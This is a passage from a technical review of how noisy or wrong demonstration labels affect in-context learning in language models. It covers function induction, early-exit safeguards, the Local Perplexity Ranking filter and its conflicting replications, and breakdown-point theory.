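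The study also helps explain why larger models are more likely to follow flipped labels. The researchers measured how strongly the examples and the ordinary meanings of the label words each influenced the answer. The two influences were about equal in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Both were stronger in the 8-billion-parameter version, but the influence of the examples increased more, so that model tended to follow flipped labels.

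A model can also learn a consistent error as a rule and apply it to new cases. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. In the main evaluation, none of the examples had the answer expected for the new sum, so the models could not copy it. All six models learned to add one, and the newest did so almost perfectly with eight examples.

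Ye and colleagues traced this ability in Gemma-2 9B to a mechanism they call function induction. Some attention heads register the difference between the expected sum and the answer in the example. Others, in later layers, retrieve that difference and apply it to the new sum. With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of the later heads with their outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums, that rate fell to 0%, and the model answered every sum normally.

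That change corrected the model by the standard of ordinary arithmetic. But the same six heads also helped it with addition in base 8 and with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. Disabling them to protect against wrong examples would therefore damage the model's ability to learn unfamiliar tasks. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports a similar drawback for copying heads. When a prompt mixed useful and irrelevant text, blocking the heads' attention to that text slightly reduced support for the right answer in all five models tested.

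### How far copying explains free-text errors

The studies by Halawi and colleagues, Liu, and Gao and Gao all used classification tasks, where the right label usually appears in the prompt. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that a model that could only copy labels would fail whenever the right one was missing from the examples. In question answering, the right answer is usually missing, yet Llama-2-7B answered many questions correctly.

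Copying can explain why that model answered "Earth" or "tissues" after seeing those words as labels, but not its correct answers or the wrong answers that appear nowhere in the prompt. Function induction goes beyond copying, but it needs examples that share a rule, and unrelated factual questions rarely do. The fraction of free-text errors that come from copying is therefore still unknown, as is the effect of removing the attention heads responsible.

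### Deleting an example or giving it a wrong label

When a wrong label replaces a correct one, the prompt loses correct evidence and gains evidence for a wrong answer. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* separated the two effects using Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option on a list. The experiment used 1,057 texts to classify, each with three correctly labelled examples in its prompt. One, two or three of these examples were then either deleted or given wrong labels.

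On average, wrong labels lowered performance by 13.1 points more than deletion did. When all three examples were changed, the difference was 27.6 points. Most of the harm in this test therefore came from adding wrong evidence. Losing correct evidence also did harm, and deleting the last correct example lowered performance by 10.1 points more than deleting the second.

For a classifier like Jev, leaving out a doubtful example is therefore better than keeping it with a label that is probably wrong. But it is hard to know which labels to doubt, and discarding examples whose labels disagreed with Jev's own answers did not help.

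The harm also grew faster than the number of wrong labels. In a separate test on easy items, scores fell by 2.9, 11.4 and 38.2 points when one, two and all three examples had wrong labels. A simple formula that added up the evidence for each option predicted only about half the extra harm from wrong labels that all named the same class.

There seems to be no equivalent test for free text. Deleting examples might do more harm there, because on a task like GeoQuery they are the model's only source for the names of tables and columns.

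### Why studies disagree about plausible errors

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* found that plausible wrong labels did more harm than random ones, while Gao and colleagues found that unrelated wrong answers did more harm than plausible ones. However, the random labels in the first study were still classes the task allowed.

Liu's test with nonsense labels is the closest equivalent in classification to an unrelated answer, and it almost eliminated right answers. The three studies suggest that labels from outside the task do the most harm, followed by plausible wrong labels and then random labels from the permitted list. This ranking is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks, and every label in Liu's prompts was nonsense.

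Plausible labels in classification may also do more harm because they match more often. If wrong labels are drawn from only three similar classes, two mislabelled examples of the same class have a one-in-three chance of getting the same wrong label. With 100 classes and errors spread evenly, the chance is about 1%. Matching errors are especially harmful, so they may account for some of the 3.1-point difference between the two kinds of noise.

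The choice of metric explains little of the disagreement, because Gao and colleagues found unrelated answers worse under both exact match and BLEU. The range of possible outputs matters more, because Jev has to choose from the list, so an unrelated label cannot make it answer in the wrong form.

The free-text results best fit the explanation that the model fails to recognise the task. This would explain why extra examples lowered scores when unrelated errors were common, but usually raised them when the errors were plausible. A more direct test would be to repeat the experiment with and without a clear instruction. If the instruction removed most of the difference in scores between the two kinds of error, failure to recognise the task would be the likely cause.

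### Correct examples that lower accuracy

An example can do harm even when its label is correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited film-review examples to change their sentiment and updated the labels to match. For instance, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence calling a film wonderful, and its label from positive to negative. The prompts contained 32 examples and an explicit instruction to classify sentiment.

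When all 32 examples were edited this way, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. As a control, the researchers replaced the example sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". This caused only a mild loss of accuracy, so general disruption of the prompt does not explain the large drops.

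The smaller models may have overlooked the negation, in which case a sentence containing "wonderful" and labelled "negative" would have had the effect of a mislabelled example. Qiu and colleagues argue against this explanation because further tests suggested that the models could interpret reviews like the edited ones. They think the examples instead changed which features the models relied on, for example by making reversals of sentiment seem typical of the task.

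The effect was smaller in logical reasoning. The researchers added distracting facts to the examples and reordered the premises, but kept the reasoning and answers correct. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.8% with clean examples, 51.9% with altered ones and 53.0% with no examples. Qwen3.5-27B lost only half a point.

Examples can therefore do harm even when their labels are correct. Wrong labels did cause the losses in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which changed only the labels. In both cases, the examples seem to lead the model towards a pattern that does not suit the question. A filter that removes only examples with wrong labels would leave Qiu and colleagues' edited examples in the prompt.

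### The effect of a longer prompt

Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, which can affect a model regardless of what the examples contain. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how far examples moved a model's internal vectors, then replaced the examples with random text of the same length. In Llama 3.3 70B, the random text moved the vectors 79% as far as the real examples did. In nine of the 12 models, it moved them less than a third as far.

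Subtracting the movement due to length leaves an estimate of the movement due to content. In news classification, models with more content-related movement tended to gain more from examples, with a correlation of 0.65 across ten models. Without Granite 8B, the correlation fell to 0.50. A large internal change therefore does not by itself show that examples are misleading a model.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.3% without examples and 55.9% with them. When Ovcharov left the examples in the prompt but blocked attention to them from the final position, the model scored 59.3%. This suggests that the examples' content, not their length, lowered the score. But with 204 test items, the difference between 55.9% and 59.3% is only about seven answers. The study also did not test wrong labels. Adding random-text prompts to the noise experiments would show how much of the loss comes from wrong answers and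 how much from having unhelpful text in the prompt.

### Stopping before the last layer

If wrong examples take effect mainly in the later layers, a model might avoid some of the harm by answering from an earlier layer, which is called early exit. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) turned early exit into a practical safeguard in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. Their system checks the model's prediction after each layer in the second half of the network and stops when the most likely answer passes a confidence threshold. If no answer passes, the system uses the one the model gives without the examples.

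The threshold was chosen by comparing the system's errors on questions with known answers to those of the same model without any examples. The aim was to keep the system's average error rate no more than a chosen margin, such as 5 percentage points, above the no-example rate. The method stayed within its margin on eight classification tasks with four Llama models, including Llama-2-7B, and with various mixtures of helpful and harmful prompts. At a 5-point margin, it used 53% fewer layers on average than an earlier way of setting the threshold.

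The only test on free text used SQuAD 2.0 and T5-Large, an older model from Google. It tested misleading passages rather than wrong examples. The system fell back on the answer generated without a passage for 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of the others. When it did so for a question with a misleading passage, the fallback answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. But 97% of the answers to questions with misleading passages still came from a model that had read the passage.

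The limit applies to the average error rate, so the model can still do badly on individual prompts. It is also guaranteed only if future questions and prompts resemble those used to set the threshold. Wynn and colleagues leave prompts that mix good and bad material for future work, although most prompts drawn from a noisy pool contain both. They also warn that the method may work less well for long answers, because it measures confidence one token at a time.

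Keeping a model's score close to what it would be without examples is most useful when that score is already high. On Gao and colleagues' two code datasets, Llama-2-7B did far better with examples from a pool full of plausible errors than with no examples. A system could therefore keep the model close to its no-example score on those datasets and still lose most of the benefit of the examples.

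## Tests of filtering by local perplexity, from 5% to 90% noise

A filter can keep wrong examples out of the prompt if it can recognise them without knowing the right answers. Gao and colleagues designed one called Local Perplexity Ranking (LPR), which compares each retrieved example with similar examples from the pool and replaces it if its perplexity is comparatively high. In their tests, LPR recovered much of the lost score when up to 60% of the pool was noise, but very little when 80% or 90% was irrelevant noise. A second team ran LPR on four of the same datasets and got much worse results, even with clean pools.

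### Why high perplexity does not identify a wrong label

LPR relies on mismatched words seldom occurring together. "Earth" rarely appears near "cells" and "organ" in ordinary text, so a language model gives it a low probability as the answer to a question about organs. Gao and colleagues computed Llama-2-7B's perplexity on correct and corrupted versions of their six datasets, and the corrupted examples tended to have higher perplexity. Relevant noise raised perplexity slightly less than irrelevant noise, since a plausible wrong answer such as "tissues" fits the passage better.

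The difference was small in both cases, so a fixed cut-off would misclassify many labels. Liang and colleagues left the input out of the calculation and measured the loss on the label alone, but the values for correct and wrong labels on NQ still overlapped heavily.

Other researchers have nevertheless built on the link between wrong labels and perplexity. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) uses examples with wrong labels to test how models handle text unlike their training data. It treats high perplexity as a sign of such text, a hypothesis taken from Gao and colleagues. One of its wrong labels is "tissues", the kind of plausible error that raises perplexity least.

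The main difficulty is that perplexity also depends on the subject, which Gao and colleagues express as an informal sum:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \text{Inherent perplexity} + \text{Matching perplexity}$$

Inherent perplexity reflects how familiar the model is with the input and its correct output. Matching perplexity is the amount a wrong output adds, and it is zero when the output is correct. Suppose a mathematics problem has a perplexity of 18 with its correct answer, and a question about daily life has a perplexity of 9 with its correct answer and 12 with a wrong one. The wrong answer has a matching perplexity of 3, but the total of 12 is still well below the mathematics problem's 18.

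The split is conceptual, and nobody can compute the second term directly without the correct answer. LPR instead uses similar examples to estimate the normal level of perplexity for the subject. The sum also doesn't account for popular misconceptions, which may be more familiar to a model than the truth. The wrong label then lowers the perplexity, and LPR will tend to keep it.

### How LPR chooses a replacement

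LPR works with any retriever. For each example that the retriever has picked, which Gao and colleagues call a candidate, it takes these steps:

1. Find the candidate's four nearest neighbours in the pool, using the similarity of their BERT vectors.
2. Compute the perplexity of all five examples, each with its label.
3. Rank the five from lowest to highest perplexity.
4. Keep the candidate if it ranks first or second.
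5. Otherwise, replace it with the nearest neighbour that ranks first or second.

The fourth step follows from a general rule. With k neighbours and a threshold γ, LPR replaces a candidate if

$$\frac{\text{rank}}{k+1} \geq \gamma$$

The default settings are k = 4 and γ = 50%. With these settings, LPR keeps the second-ranked example, which has a value of 2/5, or 40%, and replaces the third, which has a value of 60%. After the replacements, LPR sorts the examples so that the one most similar to the query comes last.

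The following perplexities are invented to illustrate the procedure. The candidate is the question about the smallest unit of an organ, with the wrong label "tissues".

| Example | Closeness to the candidate | Perplexity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | – | 11.9 | 4 |
| Neighbour A | Nearest | 10.8 | 3 |
| Neighbour B | Second | 9.7 | 2 |
| Neighbour C | Third | 13.5 | 5 |
| Neighbour D | Fourth | 8.9 | 1 |

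The candidate ranks fourth, so LPR replaces it. Neighbour A is the most similar but ranks only third, so LPR skips it. LPR selects B over D, which has the lowest perplexity, because B is closer to the candidate and therefore more likely to suit the query. A correct mathematics problem with a perplexity of 18 would stay in the prompt if at least three of its four neighbours had higher perplexities.

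The rule compares perplexities within a group, so three of the five examples fail it even if all five have correct labels. In an entirely correct pool, LPR would replace about 60% of candidates if their perplexities were typical of their groups. Each replacement swaps the retriever's choice for a neighbour that will often be less similar to the query, so LPR can lower scores when there are no errors to remove.

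With TopK, the candidates for a query are often neighbours of each other, so two of them may be replaced by the same example. The published description of LPR includes no step to prevent such duplicates.

### The two assumptions

LPR assumes that most examples in the pool have correct labels (the clean-majority assumption) and that similar examples have similar inherent perplexity. If both assumptions hold, most of a candidate's neighbours show what perplexity to expect from a correct example on that subject, and a candidate with much higher perplexity than theirs is probably wrong.

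Gao and colleagues describe both assumptions as naturally satisfied in the real world. The first is doubtful for some tasks. Jin and Zhu's audit found errors in more than half the examples in two text-to-SQL benchmarks, and in two of three cases the agents that stored every run ended up with mostly wrong memories. The error rate within a group of neighbours also matters more than the average rate for the pool. If annotators misunderstood one kind of question, most labels in that group may be wrong even when 90% of the pool is correct.

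The second assumption is more plausible for the questions than for the answers. Two questions about who wrote a novel may be nearly identical in form, but one answer is a famous name and the other an obscure one. The obscure name can have a higher perplexity even though it is correct, so LPR may discard it. Comparing neighbours removes much of the difference in perplexity between subjects, but not the difference between correct answers to similar questions.

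### Gains and costs up to 60% noise

Gao and colleagues tested LPR with the same six datasets, three retrievers and four-example prompts as their main noise experiments. LPR raised the score in all 54 conditions with irrelevant noise and in 51 of the 54 with relevant noise, with the three exceptions on the code datasets. In the best-known result, exact match on SCIQ with TopK and 60% irrelevant noise rose from 29.31 to 48.06. The largest gain in points was on GeoQuery with DPP at the same noise level, where BLEU rose from 10.61 to 33.25.

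The table gives averages over the six datasets with TopK. The last column shows how much of the loss caused by noise LPR recovered.

| Noise in the pool | Unfiltered | With LPR | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 42.2 | – |
| 20% irrelevant | 33.8 | 40.1 | 71% |
| 40% irrelevant | 25.1 | 34.7 | 55% |
| 60% irrelevant | 15.4 | 26.9 | 42% |
| 20% relevant | 39.5 | 40.7 | 40% |
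| 40% relevant | 35.3 | 38.2 | 39% |
| 60% relevant | 30.1 | 34.2 | 33% |

As irrelevant noise increases, LPR gains more points but recovers a smaller share of the points lost to noise. Its gain of 18.75 points on SCIQ recovers less than half the loss, compared with 78% at 20% noise. LPR also recovers a smaller share of the loss from relevant noise than from irrelevant noise, which would be expected if plausible wrong labels raise perplexity less.

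At 60% irrelevant noise, LPR recovered 44% of the loss on SQuAD and 48% on SCIQ, but only 26% on NQ and 30% on WebQ. The passages in SQuAD and SCIQ probably help, because they contain the right answer and so make it more predictable. On NQ and WebQ, the model has only the question and what it learned in training, so a correct name that was rare in the training data may be no more predictable than a wrong one.

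On clean pools, LPR lowered the score in nine of the 18 combinations of dataset and retriever. The largest loss was on NL2Bash with DPP, where BLEU fell from 37.77 to 35.85. The score rose in the other nine, by up to 3.3 points on SCIQ with DPP. Part of this gain may come from removing errors already in the original datasets.

The same effect makes it hard to interpret the gains that Gao and colleagues report at 5% noise. Even with no added noise, LPR raised the average on the four question-answering and reading datasets by 0.8 points with Random and 0.7 with DPP, and barely changed it with TopK.

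Gao and colleagues' successful filter for classification compared the classes of neighbours, not their perplexity, so it does not support this part of LPR.

### Changing the settings and the length of the prompt

LPR does not need exact settings. Gao and colleagues tried two, four and six neighbours, and the gains soon levelled off. A threshold of 75%, which keeps the three lowest-ranked examples by perplexity instead of two, still improved scores. Stricter thresholds worked better, especially at 60% noise, where a looser threshold lets more wrong examples through.

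They also found neighbours with BM25, which compares words instead of BERT vectors, and the average for TopK at 60% irrelevant noise was still 26.9. Without the final sorting step, the average fell only to 25.6, which supports their view that the perplexity ranking accounts for most of the improvement.

Individual results changed much more than these averages. On SCIQ with TopK, the score fell from 48.06 to 38.90 with BM25 and to 41.03 without sorting, so the gain over unfiltered prompting was only 10 to 12 points. On NL2Bash with DPP, most of the improvement depended on the order of the examples. Unfiltered prompting scored 11.16, LPR without sorting scored 13.09, and LPR with sorting scored 27.84.

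Even with filtering, shorter prompts scored higher when irrelevant noise was common. On GeoQuery with TopK and 60% irrelevant noise, LPR scored 37.08 with two examples, 24.39 with four and 13.09 with eight. On SCIQ, the corresponding scores were 49.88, 48.06 and 28.10. LPR leaves some wrong examples in place, and a longer prompt contains more of them. On GeoQuery, reducing the prompt from four examples to two raised the score almost as much as applying LPR to a four-example prompt.

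LPR can also filter examples that include reasoning steps. Gao and colleagues tested it on the two code datasets with Auto-CoT, a method that assembles such examples automatically. At 60% irrelevant noise, LPR raised the average BLEU score from 10.86 to 27.32. With ordinary TopK examples, it raised the average from 9.96 to 23.93. Llama-2-7B scored 7.46 without examples, so the noise had removed almost all the examples' benefit before LPR filtered them.

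### When most of the pool is wrong

Gao and colleagues raised the noise ratio to as much as 90% on NQ, WebQ, SQuAD and SCIQ to see what happens when the clean-majority assumption fails. The table gives average exact match with TopK. The average for a clean pool without filtering was 44.0.

| Noise ratio | Irrelevant, unfiltered | Irrelevant, LPR | Relevant, unfiltered | Relevant, LPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
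| 60% | 18.08 | 28.08 | 29.55 | 34.48 |
| 70% | 14.62 | 18.24 | 26.02 | 29.23 |
| 80% | 10.16 | 10.96 | 23.28 | 25.87 |
| 90% | 6.25 | 7.17 | 21.21 | 22.68 |

With irrelevant noise, LPR gained 10 points at 60%, 3.6 at 70% and less than one at 80% and 90%. It recovered 39% of the loss at 60% noise but only about 2% at 80%. With relevant noise, the gain fell more gradually, from 4.9 points to 1.5.

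The filter still worked at 60% noise. LPR compares the neighbours' perplexity rather than taking a vote among them, so one correct example in a group of five can have the lowest perplexity even if the other four are wrong. A group contains at least one correct example 92% of the time at 60% noise, compared with 41% at 90%. LPR is more reliable when most examples are correct, but it does not strictly require this, and these results do not suggest a sudden failure at 50% noise.

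LPR did not lower scores in any of the 24 high-noise conditions that Gao and colleagues tested with the three retrievers. At 80% irrelevant noise, it raised the average score by 3.3 points with Random, 0.8 with TopK and 0.1 with DPP. Even the best of these results was an average of only 11.24, so most answers were still wrong.

### Comparing more examples

Gao and colleagues also tested a global ranking, which compares many more examples. It takes a large set of candidates, such as 100, and puts those with the lowest perplexity into the prompt, without adjusting for differences between subjects. The table shows exact-match scores for the four question-answering and reading datasets, averaged over the three retrievers.

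| Noise in the pool | Global ranking | LPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.74 | 42.97 |
| 20% irrelevant | 39.68 | 40.76 |
| 40% irrelevant | 35.49 | 35.28 |
| 60% irrelevant | 30.17 | 27.86 |
| 20% relevant | 39.99 | 41.83 |
| 40% relevant | 37.85 | 39.12 |
| 60% relevant | 32.63 | 34.31 |

Global ranking was better than LPR at 60% irrelevant noise and about equal at 40%. At 60% noise, a set of 100 examples contains about 40 correct ones, which is plenty for a method that needs only four. LPR chooses from groups of five, which may contain just one or two correct examples.

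The larger set is a disadvantage when there is less noise. Global ranking selects text that is easy to predict, whether or not it suits the query. With TopK and a clean pool, global ranking scored 40.57, compared with 43.94 for LPR and 44.00 with no filter, so it lost most of the benefit of choosing similar examples. It was also worse than LPR at every level of relevant noise. Plausible errors raise perplexity only slightly, so a difference in subject can easily hide them.

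Global ranking took an average of 3.05 hours, and LPR took 0.57. This ratio of about five is expected from the number of examples each method scores. For a four-example prompt, LPR computes perplexity for 20 examples (four groups of five), while global ranking computes it for 100. Because an example's perplexity does not depend on the query, a system could compute it once for the whole pool and store the result, which would remove most of the difference in time. LPR's higher score when noise is low or plausible is a better reason to prefer it.

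### Weaker gains with smaller models

LPR helped less with smaller models. The table gives the points each model lost at 60% irrelevant noise and the points LPR recovered, averaged across the datasets.

| Model | Points lost to noise | Points recovered by LPR | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 7.1 | 0.5 | 6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 8.3 | 2.0 | 24% |
| OPT-6.7B | 15.8 | 5.2 | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.7 | 7.8 | 50% |
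| Llama-2-13B | 26.2 | 11.5 | 44% |

The smaller OPT models had lost fewer points, but they recovered a smaller share of them. Gao and colleagues explain this through their second assumption, arguing that a weak model cannot measure the similarity of examples precisely, so the neighbours may not have comparable inherent perplexity.

This explanation does not fit the procedure very well, because BERT finds the neighbours whichever model answers the questions. A simpler possibility is that a weak model has learned too little to give correct answers a clearly higher probability than wrong ones. It may also make poor use of the correct examples that LPR supplies. Using one model to rank the examples and another to answer would separate these causes. Liang and colleagues did this for their own filter, which uses a different measure, the Sample Cleanliness Score. A 1.3-billion-parameter model ranked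 the examples almost as well as Llama-2-7B. A small model's probabilities can therefore be informative, though perhaps not in the way LPR uses them.

### Conflicting results from a second team

*Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation* uses LPR as a baseline for the Sample Cleanliness Score. The paper's results contradict those of Gao and colleagues. LPR scored lower than unfiltered prompting in 82 of 108 conditions, which cover four datasets, three retrievers, and pools with no noise or up to 80% noise of either kind.

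The table shows how many points LPR added or removed with TopK in each study.

| Dataset | No noise: Gao | No noise: Liang | 60% irrelevant: Gao | 60% irrelevant: Liang | 60% relevant: Gao | 60% relevant: Liang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | −1.1 | −4.7 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +3.5 | −2.9 |
| WebQ | −0.9 | −17.6 | +6.5 | −1.4 | +2.4 | −7.1 |
| SCIQ | +1.4 | −4.9 | +18.8 | +4.3 | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| SQuAD | +0.3 | +0.4 | +12.2 | −2.7 | +7.0 | −5.4 |

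The largest conflict is on WebQ with a clean pool, where LPR lowered the score from 44.11 to 26.49 in Liang and colleagues' tests. The test set has 1,213 questions, so chance cannot explain a drop of this size. On SCIQ with TopK and 20% irrelevant noise, LPR scored 64.14, while deleting a random fifth of the pool scored 68.05.

Noise also affected LPR differently in the two studies. Gao and colleagues found that its advantage almost disappeared at 80% irrelevant noise. In Liang and colleagues' runs, LPR beat unfiltered prompting in none of the 12 conditions at 20% irrelevant noise, but in 10 of 12 at 80%. Some of those gains were tiny, such as 0.04 points on SQuAD with TopK. Liang and colleagues criticise LPR for failing when noise is high, but in their results it mostly hurt performance when noise was low. With relevant noise, it improved performance in only two of 48 conditions.

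Several differences between the studies could have contributed. Liang and colleagues do not report the number of neighbours, the threshold or the order of examples they used for LPR. Even the programming language can matter, because the same formula keeps three out of five examples instead of two if the language counts positions from zero. But Gao and colleagues still found gains with looser thresholds, so this difference alone would probably not reverse the result.

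LPR may also have replaced similar examples with much less similar ones. In Liang and colleagues' clean WebQ pool, TopK beat Random by 21.5 points without filtering, but by only 4.5 points with LPR. Gao and colleagues' corresponding figures were 9.8 and 7.3 points. A difference in how the teams searched for neighbours could explain this. On SCIQ and SQuAD, however, choosing similar examples had little or no benefit, so such a difference would not explain why LPR also lowered Liang and colleagues' scores with random examples, from 74.83 to 69.43 on SCIQ and from 34.70 to 28.27 on SQuAD.

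The models may have differed too. Gao and colleagues used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, while Liang and colleagues name only Llama-2-7B, which may mean the base version. The two teams also used different prompts and got different scores with clean examples and no filtering. Liang and colleagues don't state how many examples their prompts contained, but this is a less likely cause, because Gao and colleagues found that LPR usually helped under noise with two, four and eight examples.

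Both papers also contain signs of reporting errors. In Liang and colleagues' results for NQ with relevant noise, LPR has the same four scores with TopK as with DPP. In the same paper, LPR's clean SQuAD score is 34.87 with TopK but 28.27 with Random and 26.03 with DPP, and 20% irrelevant noise lowers the TopK score to 26.13. In Gao and colleagues' BM25 test, the NL2Bash scores with Random are the same as the WebQ scores with DPP, both on clean pools and at every level of irrelevant noise. These repetitions cast doubt on individual figures, but they are too few to explain the conflict as a whole.

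Gao and colleagues proposed LPR, and Liang and colleagues used it as a baseline for a rival filter, so both teams had an interest in the outcome. Researchers often put more effort into tuning their own method than a competitor's. Gao and colleagues have released their code, so a third team could run LPR with either study's settings.

Such a test should score the answers and also count the wrong examples in the prompts before and after filtering. If the count barely changes, perplexity is failing to identify the errors. If it falls sharply but scores also fall, LPR is finding the errors but replacing useful examples along with them. Until such a test is run, the gains in Gao and colleagues' tests are not a reliable estimate of how LPR will perform on another pool, and anyone using it should first check what harm it does on a small set of examples with verified labels.

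## Theory: what a filter can recover when most examples are wrong

The two teams that tested LPR disagree about how well it works, and neither calculated the best result it could achieve. We can derive this limit from LPR's rule if we assume that perplexity separates right labels from wrong ones perfectly. The calculation below, which is not from a published source, shows that a ranking filter can still help when most examples in the pool are wrong, whereas a filter that relies on agreement may fail.

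### The most that LPR could recover

Assume that each label in the pool is wrong with probability r, independently of the others, and that every correct example has lower perplexity than every wrong one. For each place in the prompt, LPR compares five examples and uses one of the two with the lowest perplexity. Let C be the number of correct examples among the five. If C is two or more, LPR always picks a correct one. If C is one, it does so half the time, because the correct example is equally likely to be the candidate or any of its neighbours. The expected share of correct examples in the prompt is therefore

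$$\frac{E[\min(C,2)]}{2} = 1 - r^5 - \frac{5}{2}(1-r)\,r^4$$

At 60% noise, all five examples are wrong 7.8% of the time and exactly one is correct 25.9% of the time. Subtracting the first figure and half the second from 1 gives the limit, 1 − 0.078 − 0.130, or about 79%. The limit is 95% at 40% noise, 89% at 50%, 65% at 70%, 47% at 80% and 25% at 90%. It declines smoothly through 50% noise because the rule needs only two correct examples out of five.

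The same reasoning explains why the number of neighbours mattered little in Gao and colleagues' tests. With a 50% threshold and 60% noise, the limit is 78% with two neighbours, 79% with four and 80% with six. A larger group contains more correct examples, but the rule also accepts more of the group.

The threshold matters more. With groups of five and 60% noise, the limit is 63% if the filter accepts the three lowest-ranked examples and 92% if it accepts only the lowest. At 80% noise, accepting only the lowest would raise the limit from 47% to 67%. But the stricter rule would replace about 80% of the retriever's choices instead of 60%, leaving fewer of the examples closest to the query in the prompt.

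### Why the measured gains are smaller

We can compare a filter's measured score with this limit by finding the noise level at which unfiltered prompting scores the same. For example, with TopK and 60% irrelevant noise, LPR averaged 28.1 on the four question-answering and reading datasets. Unfiltered prompting scored 28.3 at 40% noise, so LPR helped about as much as raising the correct share of the pool from 40% to 60%.

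The table shows this conversion for all of Gao and colleagues' noise ratios for TopK, with linear interpolation between the measured points. All figures are percentages of correct examples. The fourth column is for an imperfect filter that is twice as likely to pass a correct example as a wrong one, which doubles the odds that an example in the prompt is correct.

| Noise ratio | No filter | LPR's limit | Odds doubled | Implied by scores, irrelevant noise | Implied by scores, relevant noise |
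|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 99.6 | 89 | 93 | 91 |
| 40% | 60 | 95 | 75 | 78 | 75 |
| 60% | 40 | 79 | 57 | 60 | 56 |
| 70% | 30 | 65 | 46 | 40 | 39 |
| 80% | 20 | 47 | 33 | 22 | 29 |
| 90% | 10 | 25 | 18 | 12 | 17 |

As noise increases, LPR's measured gains shrink faster than the maximum possible gain. At 60% irrelevant noise, LPR achieved about half the possible improvement, but at 80% it achieved less than a tenth.

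Imperfect separation could explain much of the gap. For relevant noise, the implied shares stay within seven points of those for the filter that doubles the odds. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that wrong labels raise perplexity only slightly. For irrelevant noise, the simple model works up to 60% noise but predicts too much improvement at 80%, where the implied share is only 22%.

The conversion is rough because using less similar examples also lowers the scores. At 80% irrelevant noise, even a small change in the score would noticeably change the implied share.

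Clustered errors would lower the limit. If the five examples in a group were always all correct or all wrong, ranking them could not help. Gao and colleagues corrupted each label separately, so clustering in the pool is unlikely to explain much of their results. But examples chosen by TopK often share neighbours, so a few wrong labels can affect several places in the same prompt. At 80% irrelevant noise, the implied share was 29% with Random and 22% with TopK. This difference is consistent with such an effect but does not prove it.

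### When a filter relies on agreement

Some filters look for the answer on which most sources agree. Whether such a vote survives a wrong majority depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error gives the same rival answer, the rival wins as soon as the noise ratio passes 50%. If the errors are spread evenly over m rivals, each rival gets a share of r/m, and the correct answer stays ahead as long as

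$$1-r > \frac{r}{m}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r < \frac{m}{m+1}$$

When wrong votes are spread evenly across the wrong answers, the correct answer in a four-class task leads until 75% of the votes are wrong. With ten classes, it leads until 90% are wrong. Real errors are rarely spread so evenly, and the limit then depends on the most common wrong answer. If that answer receives a share q of the wrong votes, the correct answer leads while r, the fraction of all votes that are wrong, is below 1/(1 + q). When half of all errors are the same mistake, the limit is 67%.

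These thresholds apply to large numbers of votes. With five votes and 60% noise, the correct answer wins 32% of the time if all errors agree. If no two errors agree and ties are broken at random, it wins 71% of the time.

A free-text pool usually has one label per question, so counting matching answers is impossible until someone collects more. The errors in those answers must also be independent, unlike the errors in an agent's copied records.

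### The breakdown point

In robust statistics, the standard measure of how much bad data an estimate can tolerate is its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must change to move the estimate arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) explains that the breakdown point is 1/n for the mean of n values, because one extreme value is enough, and 1/2 for the median.

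A translation-equivariant estimate of a central value can withstand wrong values only if they make up less than half of the data. Translation equivariance means that if every value rises by 100, the estimate also rises by 100. Suppose the values are 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 101.3, 101.5 and 101.8. The true values could be the first three, with the others shifted up by 100, or the last three, with the others shifted down by 100, and the data fit both explanations equally well.

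The argument depends on this symmetry. Davies and Gather change one of the shifted values by 0.01, so that the two groups no longer match exactly. The median still fails as the groups move apart, but they point out that other equivariant estimates need not fail. They also describe a signal that lies very close to a straight line, which a method might find even if 99% of the data is noise. The 50% limit therefore describes the worst case, in which the errors look just like correct data. LPR can help beyond 50% because the model's scores in the tests tended to differ between wrong and correct labels.

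Prior knowledge can also remove the limit. If the true value must lie in a known range, an estimate confined to that range cannot move arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1. But a high breakdown point does not guarantee accuracy, since an estimate that ignores the data and always returns zero also has a breakdown point of 1.

### A list of candidates instead of one answer

In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied learning when only a share α of the data is real and the rest can be anything. When α is 1/2 or less, it is generally impossible to produce a single reliable answer. They instead used list-decodable learning, which Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues had introduced in 2008. This approach returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth.

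Suppose that 20% of the data is real and the remaining 80% forms four false groups of the same size and shape. No algorithm can identify the real group, but one can report the centre of each of the five. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) describes the general case for estimating a mean, where the algorithm returns a list of candidate means whose length is proportional to 1/α, and α is the fraction of the data that is real.

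The method works because false data can shift the estimate a lot only if it differs enough from the real data for an algorithm to separate it into its own group. For data with spread σ, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of about σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, so accuracy worsens as the real share, α, falls.

Choosing from the list then requires information from outside the data. In the semi-verified model, that information is a small set of checked examples. About log m of them are enough to choose among m candidates, so doubling the list adds only a fixed number of checks.

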